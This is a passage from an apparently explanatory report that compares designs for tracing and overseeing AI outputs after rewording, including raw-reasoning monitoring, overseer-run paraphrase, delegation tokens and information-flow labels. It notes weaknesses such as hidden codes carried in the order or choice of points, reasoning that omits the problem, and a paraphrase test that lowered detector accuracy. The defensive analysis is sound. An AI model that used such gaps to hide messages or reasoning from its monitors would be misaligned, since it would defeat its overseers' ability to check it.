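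| Signed metadata | A signed note in the file | Kept only if the new file includes it | Every company that handles the file | Screenshots and pasted text | Support in every tool |
| Search over stored outputs | The provider's copy of the original | Usually findable | The first model's provider | Short or commonplace texts | Storing private conversations |
| Raw-reasoning monitoring | The original chain of thought | Safe if someone keeps the original | The model's provider | Reasoning that omits the problem | Keeping reasoning readable |
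| Overseer-run paraphrase | Change in accuracy after rewording | The rewrite is the test | Whoever runs the model | Codes in the order or choice of points | Extra waiting time and some lost quality |
| Whole-exchange filter | The request and answer together | Mostly kept | The provider of each model | Tasks split between companies | Wrong refusals |
| Delegation token | A signed permission | Unaffected | The user's server, the agents' companies and the recipient | Wishes that software can't check | Shared infrastructure and sensitive records |
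| Information-flow labels | A record of what the model read | Unaffected inside the system | Whoever runs the agents and tools | Labels that spread to everything | Unfinished tasks |
| Checks on actions and effects | Commands and their results | Unaffected | Whoever controls the tools | Bad reasons behind permitted actions | Tests and approvals |

Most designs that tolerate rewriting depend on a step taken before the rewriter starts. A provider stores the answer or the raw reasoning, the traveller signs the permission, or software labels the data. An agent's permissions work the same way if the overseer fixes them in advance. Filters and tests of results are exceptions because they examine the rewritten content or its effects. They work when the harm is visible there, but they reveal little about its source.

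The overseer-run paraphrase works because the overseer chooses the rewriter and keeps the original for comparison. But controlling the rewriter is not enough by itself. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing documents before checking them would help a detector tell AI text from human text. With five paraphrases each of 100 human and 100 machine documents, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser had replaced much of each author's style with its own. Paraphrasing is useful for removing a hidden code from a model's reasoning, but counterproductive when the overseer needs the wording as evidence.

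Cooperation is much easier to arrange inside one organisation. A company that runs its own agents can keep the raw reasoning, label its data, restrict permissions and test results without asking anyone else, so it can combine several of these designs instead of relying on one. The newspaper has only the tenant's reworded page. It can check the advice against the contract, but it can find out whether Claude wrote the first draft only if Anthropic kept the answer and is willing to search for it.
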